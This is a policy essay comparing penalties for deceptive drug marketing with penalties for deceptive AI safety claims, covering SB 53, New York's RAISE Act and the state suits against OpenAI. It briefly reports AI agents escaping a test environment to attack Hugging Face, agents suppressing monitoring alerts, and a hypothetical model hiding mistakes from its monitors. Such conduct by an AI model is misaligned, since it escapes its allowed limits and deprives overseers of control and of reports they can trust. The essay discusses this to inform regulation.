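France's competition authority fined Novartis, Roche and Genentech a total of €444 million in September 2020 (Autorité de la concurrence, *L'Autorité sanctionne les 3 laboratoires Novartis, Roche et Genentech*, 2020). According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, it fined Novartis €385 million for a campaign between 2008 and 2013 to discredit Avastin as an eye treatment, and Roche and Genentech jointly just over €59 million. Novartis's fine was about 1 per cent of its worldwide sales in 2019, while French law, like EU law,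 allows up to 10 per cent.

The Paris Court of Appeal overturned the decision in February 2023. It reasoned that a 2011 French law on off-label prescribing had taken Avastin off the market for this eye disease, so the two drugs no longer competed and Novartis could not have pushed Avastin out. The court also held that the companies had a right to contribute to the public debate about Avastin if they did so in an accurate and measured way. This resembles the protection *Caronia* gave to truthful promotion in the United States.

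In its *Arrêt du 25 juin 2025* (2025), France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, then partly annulled the appeal ruling. According to Van Bael & Bellis (2025), this reinstated the authority's decision and sent the case back to the lower court. Seventeen years after the campaign began, the French courts still had not settled whether it was illegal. In Italy, the competition authority fined Roche and Novartis about €180 million over similar claims in 2014, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the decision in 2019.

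Competition law can punish this kind of deception only in some circumstances. In the Teva case, the Commission had to show that the company dominated a market, and one of Teva's arguments on appeal is that the Commission defined that market too narrowly. The French case depended on whether two drugs competed at all. A company that misreports a failed trial might not dominate its market or harm any particular rival. These cases are better evidence that regulators can calculate large fines from sales than that competition law is a good way to police what drug companies tell doctors.

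### Senator Warren's bill

American law does not generally tie penalties for deceptive drug marketing to a company's revenue. In January 2015 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an automatic charge based on profit instead. The U.S. Senate's *Medical Innovation Act of 2015* (2015) would have applied to a drug maker that met three conditions:

- It had agreed within the past five years to pay a federal agency at least $1 million in a settlement over an alleged violation. Settlements that involved no alleged crime, no fraud against taxpayers and no risk to public health would not count.
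- It had at least $1 billion in net income, either in the previous year or in the year of the settlement.
- It sold at least one drug with $1 billion or more in yearly sales that had grown partly out of government-funded research.

Each year the company would owe 1 per cent of its net income for each qualifying drug, on top of the settlement. A company with $5 billion in net income and three qualifying drugs would pay $150 million a year, or $750 million over five years if nothing changed. The money would go to the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. If the company did not pay, its qualifying drugs would count as misbranded.

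Warren called the bill "a swear jar" and said that, had it been in force over the previous five years, it would have given the institutes an extra $6 billion a year, roughly 20 per cent more, according to Medical Economics. Industry groups said it would lead to fewer medicines and "lost jobs", Inside Health Policy reported. The bill died in committee.

An automatic charge has the advantage that the company cannot bargain it down, and nobody has to estimate a gain or decide how blameworthy the managers were. But this charge had little connection to the violation. The company in the example would owe the same $750 million after a $1 million settlement over a minor matter as after a $3 billion settlement over a decade of fraud.

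It would also do little to discourage a second violation. A company pays in each of the five years after a settlement, but it pays only once for a year covered by two settlements. A second settlement two years after the first therefore adds only two years of payments, and a second settlement in the same year as the first adds none.

Another weakness of the 2015 bill was that it applied to settlements and consent decrees, which are court-approved settlements, but not to verdicts. If the company in the example settled a case for $1 million, it would owe about $751 million in all. It would do better to go to trial, even if it was sure to lose, as long as the judgment and legal fees came to less than that. Prosecutors who rely on settlements would have to try many more small cases.

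A later version dealt with some of these problems. *The Medical Innovation Act* (Warren, Welch and Schakowsky, 2024) describes payments that increase with the severity of the settlement penalty and also apply to companies found guilty. Its two examples of qualifying settlements are $24.75 million from Amgen in 2019 and $900 million from Biogen in 2022. Under the 2015 formula, both companies would have owed the same percentage of net income for each qualifying drug, even though Biogen's settlement was 36 times as large.

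Net income is also easier to reduce than sales. A company that buys a rival or writes off a failed drug can report a loss in a year of record sales, and a fine set as a share of net income would then be zero for that year.

### What the ceilings would have meant for GSK

The $3 billion GSK paid in its 2012 settlement was 6.8 per cent of its 2011 worldwide sales of $44 billion. The table compares the payment with three ceilings, all applied to worldwide sales. The medicines rule actually counts only sales in the EU, so its ceiling would have been much lower than the figure shown.

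| Ceiling | Maximum for GSK | Compared with the $3 billion settlement | Compared with the $957 million in criminal fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1.76 billion | 59% | 1.8 times |
| 5% | $2.2 billion | 73% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | $4.4 billion | 147% | 4.6 times |

European ceilings limit fines, but victims can still sue for their losses. The fairer comparison is therefore with GSK's criminal fines, which came to only 2.2 per cent of its sales. Even a 4 per cent ceiling would have allowed fines nearly twice as large. The settlement also included about $2 billion in civil payments, part of which repaid losses to health programmes. A 4 or 5 per cent ceiling would have protected GSK if it had covered these payments as well.

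If the base amounts inferred from GSK's fines are a fair estimate of its unlawful gain, that gain was about $598 million for Paxil, Wellbutrin and Avandia. With 5 per cent interest from the middle of each violation, it had grown to about $990 million by July 2012. On this estimate, a fine at the 10 per cent ceiling would have been enough to deter GSK if it expected at least a 23 per cent chance of having to pay. The chance would have had to be at least 45 per cent with a 5 per cent ceiling and 56 per cent with a 4 per cent ceiling.

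For GSK, only the 10 per cent ceiling was high enough to deter across most of the plausible range for the chance of detection, a quarter to a half. Even this may be too optimistic, because the base amounts leave out any gain from Advair.

Applying the EU's full method to GSK would have been harder, because the result depends on which sales count as affected. At 15 per cent of all Paxil sales during the promotion, the fine would have been $1.74 billion, about eight times what GSK paid over the drug. At 15 per cent of the estimated $300 million of sales to minors with mood disorders, it would have been $45 million, about a fifth of what GSK paid. The larger fine would have punished GSK for sales to adults that nobody disputes, and the smaller one would probably have been less than its gain. Regulators who adopted this method for off-label promotion would need either a clear rule on which sales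 count or a much higher percentage for the narrower set of sales.

### When one year's revenue is too little

GSK's yearly sales were large compared with its gain from these violations. But for a company that depends on one drug, a penalty cap based on a single year's revenue can be far below the gain from years of deception.

Suppose a company sells $2 billion of one drug a year, and deception accounts for a fifth of those sales over ten years. At an 80 per cent margin, it gains $320 million a year from the deception, or $3.2 billion in all. A ceiling of 10 per cent of one year's sales limits the fine to $200 million, about 6 per cent of the gain, so the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

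Purdue's case resembles this example. A ceiling of 10 per cent of yearly sales would have allowed a fine equal to even the $2 billion loss in its plea agreement only if Purdue had sales of $20 billion a year, far more than it ever had. The American ceiling of twice the gain or loss allowed a much larger fine, although Purdue could not pay it.

Lawmakers could instead set the ceiling at 10 per cent of sales across all the years of the violation. In the one-drug example, that would raise the ceiling from $200 million to $2 billion. This is still less than the gain, but the maximum fine would grow with each year the company deceived doctors, rather than staying the same for the nine years after the first.

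### The case for and against using revenue

The best argument for using revenue is that companies publish it, while lawyers can dispute the size of an unlawful gain for years. A percentage also keeps pace with inflation and company size, unlike a fixed sum. The $10,000 fine for a misbranding felony and the £2,500 British charges for off-label promotion are trivial for a large company, but 4 per cent of sales is a serious amount for any business.

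The calculation should include the revenue of the whole corporate group, as the EU's does when a parent company had decisive influence over the subsidiary that broke the law. Otherwise a company could avoid a large fine by having a subsidiary with few or no sales, such as Pfizer's shell company, take the blame.

The disadvantage is that sales are a poor measure of what a company can afford or what it gained from deceptive marketing. For example, two companies might each have $10 billion in yearly sales, but one makes patented drugs and keeps 30 per cent as profit, while the other makes generic copies and keeps 5 per cent. A 4 per cent fine would cost each company $400 million, about 13 per cent of the first company's yearly profit and 80 per cent of the second's.

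Fining every company the same percentage of revenue also penalizes larger companies more heavily for the same gain. Suppose two companies, one with $1 billion in sales and the other with $50 billion, misreport similar trials and each gain $100 million. At 4 per cent, the smaller company pays $40 million and keeps $60 million of its gain, while the larger one pays $2 billion, twenty times its gain.

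The fine needed to deter a company depends on its gain, not its wealth, so a $400 million fine would deter both companies in this example at one-in-three odds. The large company's extra $1.6 billion adds no useful deterrence, and it increases the damage if a court punishes an honest company by mistake. Some people still think a rich company should pay more for the same offence, as rich people do in countries that scale fines to income.

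This objection is much weaker against a ceiling, because a regulator can still set a small fine for a small violation by a large company. A ceiling deters only if companies expect fines large enough to matter, however. The fines on Meta, Teva and Novartis came to between 1 and 3 per cent of a year's sales, and the medicines case against Roche resulted in no fine. These are only a few cases, and a fine well below the ceiling can still exceed the gain. But a company that estimates its risk from other companies' fines will give little weight to the maximum.

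For deceptive drug marketing, a share of the affected drug's sales seems the best starting amount, because it grows with the length and scale of the deception and doesn't require proof of what each doctor would have done otherwise. The ceiling could follow the privacy law's "whichever is higher" form, with a multiple of the unlawful gain in place of the €20 million. At 10 per cent of yearly sales or four times the gain, the one-drug company in the earlier example would face a maximum of $12.8 billion instead of $200 million. It could not pay that much, so its ability to pay, rather than the law, would limit the fine. Prosecutors would have to prove the gain only to seek more than 10 per cent of yearly sales.

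## What the drug cases suggest for deceptive safety claims by AI firms

Investigators can compare a drug maker's marketing with the trial data it had to give the FDA. By contrast, American law generally requires no approval for an AI model, and the public often has only the developer's own account of the model's testing and safeguards. A developer that wants to release a model early or impress investors may be tempted to make false or misleading claims about its risks, testing or safeguards. Several American states now have laws against such claims, but the fines are far smaller than those in the drug cases.

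### Deception, carelessness and honest mistakes

Suppose a company has developed Meridel, an invented AI model that can write software and operate other computers. The company might deceive people about its safety in any of these ways:

- It announces that outside experts checked whether Meridel could help someone make a biological weapon, when they tested only an earlier, weaker version.
- It says that it constantly monitors experimental versions of the model, when nobody reads most of the alerts.
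- It publishes a safety framework that promises to finish certain tests before any release, releases Meridel with half of them undone, and says that it followed the framework.

It would be different if the company finished every test, reasonably concluded that Meridel could not help anyone make a biological weapon, and turned out to be wrong. Researchers still disagreed about Avandia's effect on the heart two decades after its launch, and the risks of a new AI model are at least as uncertain. A fine for a careful but mistaken estimate would punish bad luck and discourage companies from publishing estimates.

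Some companies are careless without being dishonest. California's law exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believes someone reads its alerts, but has never checked, might meet the first condition but not the second. That seems a fair standard for liability. Courts could then reserve the largest penalties for companies whose own records contradicted their statements when they made them.

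A broken promise is harder to classify as deception, because a company that changes its mind about testing may not have lied when it made the promise. California avoids the problem by penalising large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, whatever they say in public. But a developer may rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

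### Fines under the new state laws

The California law, SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to "frontier models", which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. A developer of such a model may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the model or about how the developer manages that risk. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

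New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same ban and the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York and California both cut the maximum fines in their AI safety legislation by 90 per cent. New York's RAISE Act originally set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026). A later amendment brought them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King reports that the governor had pressed for lower penalties during the negotiations, and it calls the resulting stakes "modest". California legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million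 before SB 53 passed, and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

Illinois's law, signed on 7 July 2026, has the same maximum fines and starting date as New York's. From 2028, it also requires large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits may deter deception more than the fines do, because an auditor who asks for the test records could discover that a company never ran the tests.

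New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that lists their owners, addresses and contacts. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, sets the penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, at $1,000 a day, a twentieth of GSK's daily penalty in 2012.

The table compares these amounts with the yearly revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold and of one a hundred times larger. The last row shows the EU AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models.

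| Penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York or Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| New York's original maximum for a later violation | $30 million | 6% | 0.06% |
| New York, a full year without a disclosure statement | $365,000 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% ($1.5 billion) |

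GSK's criminal fines in 2012 came to 2.2 per cent of a year's sales. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.002 per cent, about a thousandth of GSK's share. If the company has a one-in-three chance of paying, that penalty deters only violations that earn it less than about $333,000. At the same odds, the attorney general would have to prove more than 300 violations in California, or about 100 in New York, to deter a deception that earns $100 million.

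Proving many violations of SB 53 could be difficult. A drug campaign can produce 160,000 false bills, each with its own penalty, but SB 53 penalises a company that "makes a statement". The natural reading is that a false sentence on a website counts as one violation, however many people read it.

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty section covers only those above the revenue threshold. A company that has raised $10 billion from investors and sold very little would owe nothing under that section. The ban also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A lie about whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves would therefore usually fall under other laws.

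### The EU, the FTC and securities law

The EU's fines could be 1,500 times larger than California's for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The European Commission has had the power to impose them since August 2026. They cover intentional or negligent breaches of the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, and false or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A false claim in an advertisement would not necessarily breach those duties. The 3 per cent is also only a maximum, and a company that knows Roche escaped a fine under the medicines rule may expect to pay far less.

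In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any deceptive claim to consumers but usually can't fine a company for its first one. It can order the company to stop, and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company disobeys. It can also seek these penalties if the company broke a specific FTC rule, or knew that the agency had found the same practice deceptive in an earlier case. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to recover consumers' money through the courts, leaving it with a slower procedure that applies only to dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

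An FTC case in 2024 shows how little a first offence can cost. The agency accused Evolv, which sells AI-assisted weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Evolv replied that the inquiry concerned its past marketing, not whether the technology worked. It settled without a fine, although some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. Texas reached a similar result that year with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The state said the company had probably misstated how rarely its software generated false information. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

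The FTC may also come to oppose the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that an executive order by President Trump opens several ways to challenge them, including one that involves the FTC. If such a challenge succeeded, companies would face neither the state fines nor a federal fine for a first deception.

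Securities law comes closest to a fine based on the unlawful gain. It forbids materially false statements in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the law, can make a company give up its profits from the violation and can seek a penalty of up to the same amount, for a total of about twice the gain. That would deter a company that faced at least an even chance of having to pay. But the agency has to show that the lie would have mattered to a reasonable investor, which may be difficult because some investors might approve of a company skipping tests to beat its rivals.

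### The suits against OpenAI

General state laws against deceptive business practices have produced the biggest cases so far, all against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). Eight more states sued separately on 14 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas that also names Altman.

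According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The states also cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and whistleblowers' warnings that OpenAI was releasing models with too little testing.

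OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026). The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The states doubt that the new version is any safer.

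California's suit, filed on 16 November, is closer to the drug cases because it compares what the company said about its testing with what it allegedly did. It concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Experimental OpenAI models were taking a cybersecurity test as agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own. Hundreds of these agents escaped the test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days.

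The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests, but had removed safeguards from the models it was testing and had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

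*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. OpenAI had said earlier that the incident did not affect its customers' data or its services.

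The alleged assurance of constant oversight is the strongest evidence of deception, if OpenAI gave it. A company that watches its agents constantly should detect an attack lasting more than two days without the victim reporting it. Much of the rest of the complaint is about unsafe testing, which can be negligent without being deceptive. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is also ambiguous. Leaving incidents out of a public list is deceptive if the company implied that the list was complete or had a legal duty to report the others. SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents to the state, but a loss of control generally counts only if it injures someone or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

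In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of a simpler violation: releasing its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so this kind of violation is much easier to prove than a lie about monitoring. If the group is right and the law required the assessments, OpenAI could owe up to $1 million for each one.

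California brought its November suit under its general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. It wants OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and surrender its profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. One defendant would owe $250,000 if the court counted a hundred misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million deceived users.

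In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, which were counted from the company's marketing materials rather than from injured patients. If a court counted copies of an AI company's safety claim the same way, it could impose far larger penalties than SB 53 allows.

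Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, plus another $10,000 for each violation that harmed an older or disabled person (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 deceived users, the basic penalty would be $1 billion.

The suits are untested, since the oldest was filed only in June. The nearest comparison is Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. The payment is about 9 per cent of Meta's yearly revenue of roughly $200 billion, which as a share of revenue is three times the EU's ceiling on fines for AI developers. The settlement covered much more than deceptive claims, so it doesn't indicate what a company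 would pay for deceptive safety claims alone. But it shows that state consumer law can cost a technology company far more than the new AI laws would.

### Which lessons carry over

Insiders are likely to be as important in AI cases as they were in drug cases, but fewer of them will know about the deception. GSK's misleading memo went to every representative who sold Paxil. A dozen people might know about a decision to skip a test of Meridel, and most of them would be well paid and hold shares whose value depends on the company's reputation.

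SB 53 forbids a developer to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only those whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. It also gives them no share of the penalty. Even at the False Claims Act's usual maximum of 30 per cent, a whistleblower would receive only $300,000 from a $1 million fine, compared with the average of $46.7 million that Dyck and colleagues found. Small fines therefore weaken deterrence both because they cost the company little and because they leave little money to reward whistleblowers.

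Outsiders can discover some AI failures that insiders don't disclose. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers, and anyone with access to a released chatbot can try to make it misbehave. Neither kind of discovery helps much with a false claim about internal tests, because outsiders can't see what the company ran.

Delay may weaken penalties even more in AI than it did in medicine. The median delay in the kickback cases was 3.8 years. In that time an AI company would probably have replaced its model several times, so an order to correct its safety claims would come too late to help people who had relied on them. If the company earned 30 per cent a year on an unlawful gain of $1 billion, and had a one-in-three chance of being caught, that delay would raise the fine needed to deter it from $3 billion to about $8.1 billion.

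Companies will bargain in AI cases too. A judge asked to shut down a chatbot with millions of users will feel much the same pressure as the prosecutors who spared Pfizer from exclusion. A settlement without admissions could also do more harm than in a drug case, because the test records it leaves unpublished might reveal a danger that other models share.

However, the law cannot measure the loss in the same way, because the government does not pay when a user relies on a false claim about ChatGPT's safety. The exception is when a developer uses false safety claims to win a government contract. On a $200 million contract, triple damages under the False Claims Act could reach $600 million, although courts often subtract the value of what the government received. Whistleblowers could also claim their usual share. Prosecutors can already seek these damages, which are probably the most powerful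 American penalty for lies of this kind.

An AI company can also gain from deception in ways that don't appear in its sales figures. Suppose Meridel's developer raises $10 billion by selling new shares amounting to 2 per cent of the company, which investors value at $500 billion. If they had known about the missing tests, they would have valued it at $450 billion and paid $9 billion for the same stake. The lie brought in an extra $1 billion, even if it sold no subscriptions. An executive who sells $100 million of their own shares at the inflated price gains $10 million, and keeps it even if the share price later falls.

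AI differs from the drug cases most in the size of the possible harm. If each Meridel-like release carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $1 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from liability would be only $50 million. It would have no financial reason to guard against the other 95 per cent of the expected harm. Vioxx and OxyContin also did more harm than their makers could have paid for, but that harm built up over years, while people could still act on warnings. Penalties for AI firms have to apply to the false claim itself, whether or not anyone is hurt, as they did when GSK left Avandia data out of its reports.

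### Four ways to set the penalty

Suppose Meridel's developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and earns $10 million a day more in profit from Meridel than from its old model. By falsely claiming that it has finished its tests, the company releases Meridel 50 days early and gains $500 million. If it has a one-in-three chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $1.5 billion to make the false claim unprofitable on average.

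| Penalty | Cost to the company if caught | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for ten violations | $10 million | $3.3 million |
| Three times the gain | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| 3% of yearly revenue | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| 2.5% of daily revenue for 50 days | $171 million | $57 million |
| A 50-day halt to sales of Meridel | $500 million | $167 million |
| A 150-day halt | $1.5 billion | $500 million |

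A fine based on the gain rises with the profit from the lie, but it requires an estimate of that gain. In this example, the court would need to know when the company would have finished its tests and how much more Meridel earned than the old model. Drug prosecutors found similar questions hard to answer even with years of prescription data. Internal release schedules might help, since AI companies presumably plan their launches carefully.

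The revenue-based fine matches the amount needed for deterrence only by coincidence. If the company had gained $2 billion, deterring it would take a fine of $6 billion, four times the EU's ceiling. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that made the same $500 million gain by selling overvalued shares would face a fine of at most €15 million. Revenue is a worse guide to the gain for AI developers than for drug makers, because investors pay for what they expect a developer to earn years later. Capping fines at a multiple of the gain, as suggested for drug makers, would help if the gain included money raised from investors.

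Such a fine could be more than the company can pay, as Purdue's was. Some AI developers have very high valuations but spend most of their cash on computing, so Coffee's equity fine may suit them better than it suits drug makers. A company worth $500 billion could pay a $1.5 billion fine by issuing shares worth about 0.3 per cent of its value.

Daily fines work best for violations that everyone can see, such as a missing risk assessment. The company is almost certain to be caught, so the fine need only exceed what it gains from each day of delay. Meridel gains $10 million a day, or about 7 per cent of its daily revenue. The EU's medicines rule caps daily fines at 2.5 per cent of daily revenue, and New York's fine of $1,000 a day is one ten-thousandth of Meridel's gain. Daily fines are less useful against a hidden lie, because the company doesn't expect anyone to discover it and start the fines.

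A halt to deployment can penalize a company regardless of how much cash it has, and it removes the danger as well as the profit. A 50-day halt takes back the 50 days the company gained, but if the chance of being caught is one in three, the halt would need to last 150 days to deter deception. That figure is probably too high, since some customers would move to a rival during the halt and never return.

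Halting sales of one model would usually do less damage than excluding a drug, because patients may have no substitute for a medicine, while Meridel's users could go back to the older version. But halting sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

Two states have therefore asked for more than fines. Arkansas wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. Florida asked in September for a halt to ChatGPT's development while its case is pending. A halt before trial would impose most of the punishment before anyone had proved a violation, so a court should require strong evidence of immediate danger. An order to complete the missing safety work, such as finishing the promised tests under an auditor's supervision, would be easier to justify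 because the company could end it by doing what it said it had already done.

The best response to a knowing deception is probably a large fine combined with a narrow halt. The fine has to be large because some lies are never discovered, and the halt keeps the company from profiting further while it completes the tests. Daily fines could handle late or missing documents.

### Whether heavy penalties would silence companies

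The main objection to heavy penalties, as with drug makers, is that they may discourage accurate and useful reports. Suppose Meridel's developer discovers that its agents sometimes hide mistakes from the people monitoring them, and publishing the finding would earn the company $2 million in goodwill. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a court will wrongly find the report misleading and impose the maximum penalty, the expected cost of publishing is $10,000 when the maximum is $1 million, but $15 million when it is $1.5 billion.

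The suits against OpenAI give this objection some support. The states cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack. California also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that candour gives prosecutors evidence. But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding most of its incidents and resisting subpoenas when the fines under SB 53 were only $1 million, which suggests that small penalties don't guarantee openness.

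To reduce the risk that companies stay silent, legislators can protect honest reports, as the good-faith exception does, and require companies to publish. SB 53 makes large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model, so omitting the summary is a violation. This works only if the penalty for failing to report is comparable to the penalty for lying. If a lie could cost $1.5 billion and a missing report at most $1 million, a company with alarming test results would pay the $1 million and publish nothing.

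Confidential reporting may also help. California keeps incident reports to its emergency services office out of public records, so a developer can warn the state without alarming its customers. Arlen and Kraakman's argument for smaller fines on companies that report themselves also applies. A developer that finds its monitoring has failed and reports it within days should pay much less than one that waits for a victim to complain.

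Heavy penalties could also make safety frameworks vaguer. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but lets each company choose its own thresholds and tests. A company that faces a large fine for breaking its promises will be tempted to promise only "appropriate" testing, which gives the independent auditors in Illinois little to check. Regulators could address this by setting some minimum tests themselves, as the FDA does for drugs. That is difficult while experts still disagree about which tests predict dangerous behaviour, and rules written now could soon be out of date.

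Losing some of these statements would do no harm. If a developer stops advertising constant monitoring because it can't show that anyone reads the alerts, its customers are better informed.
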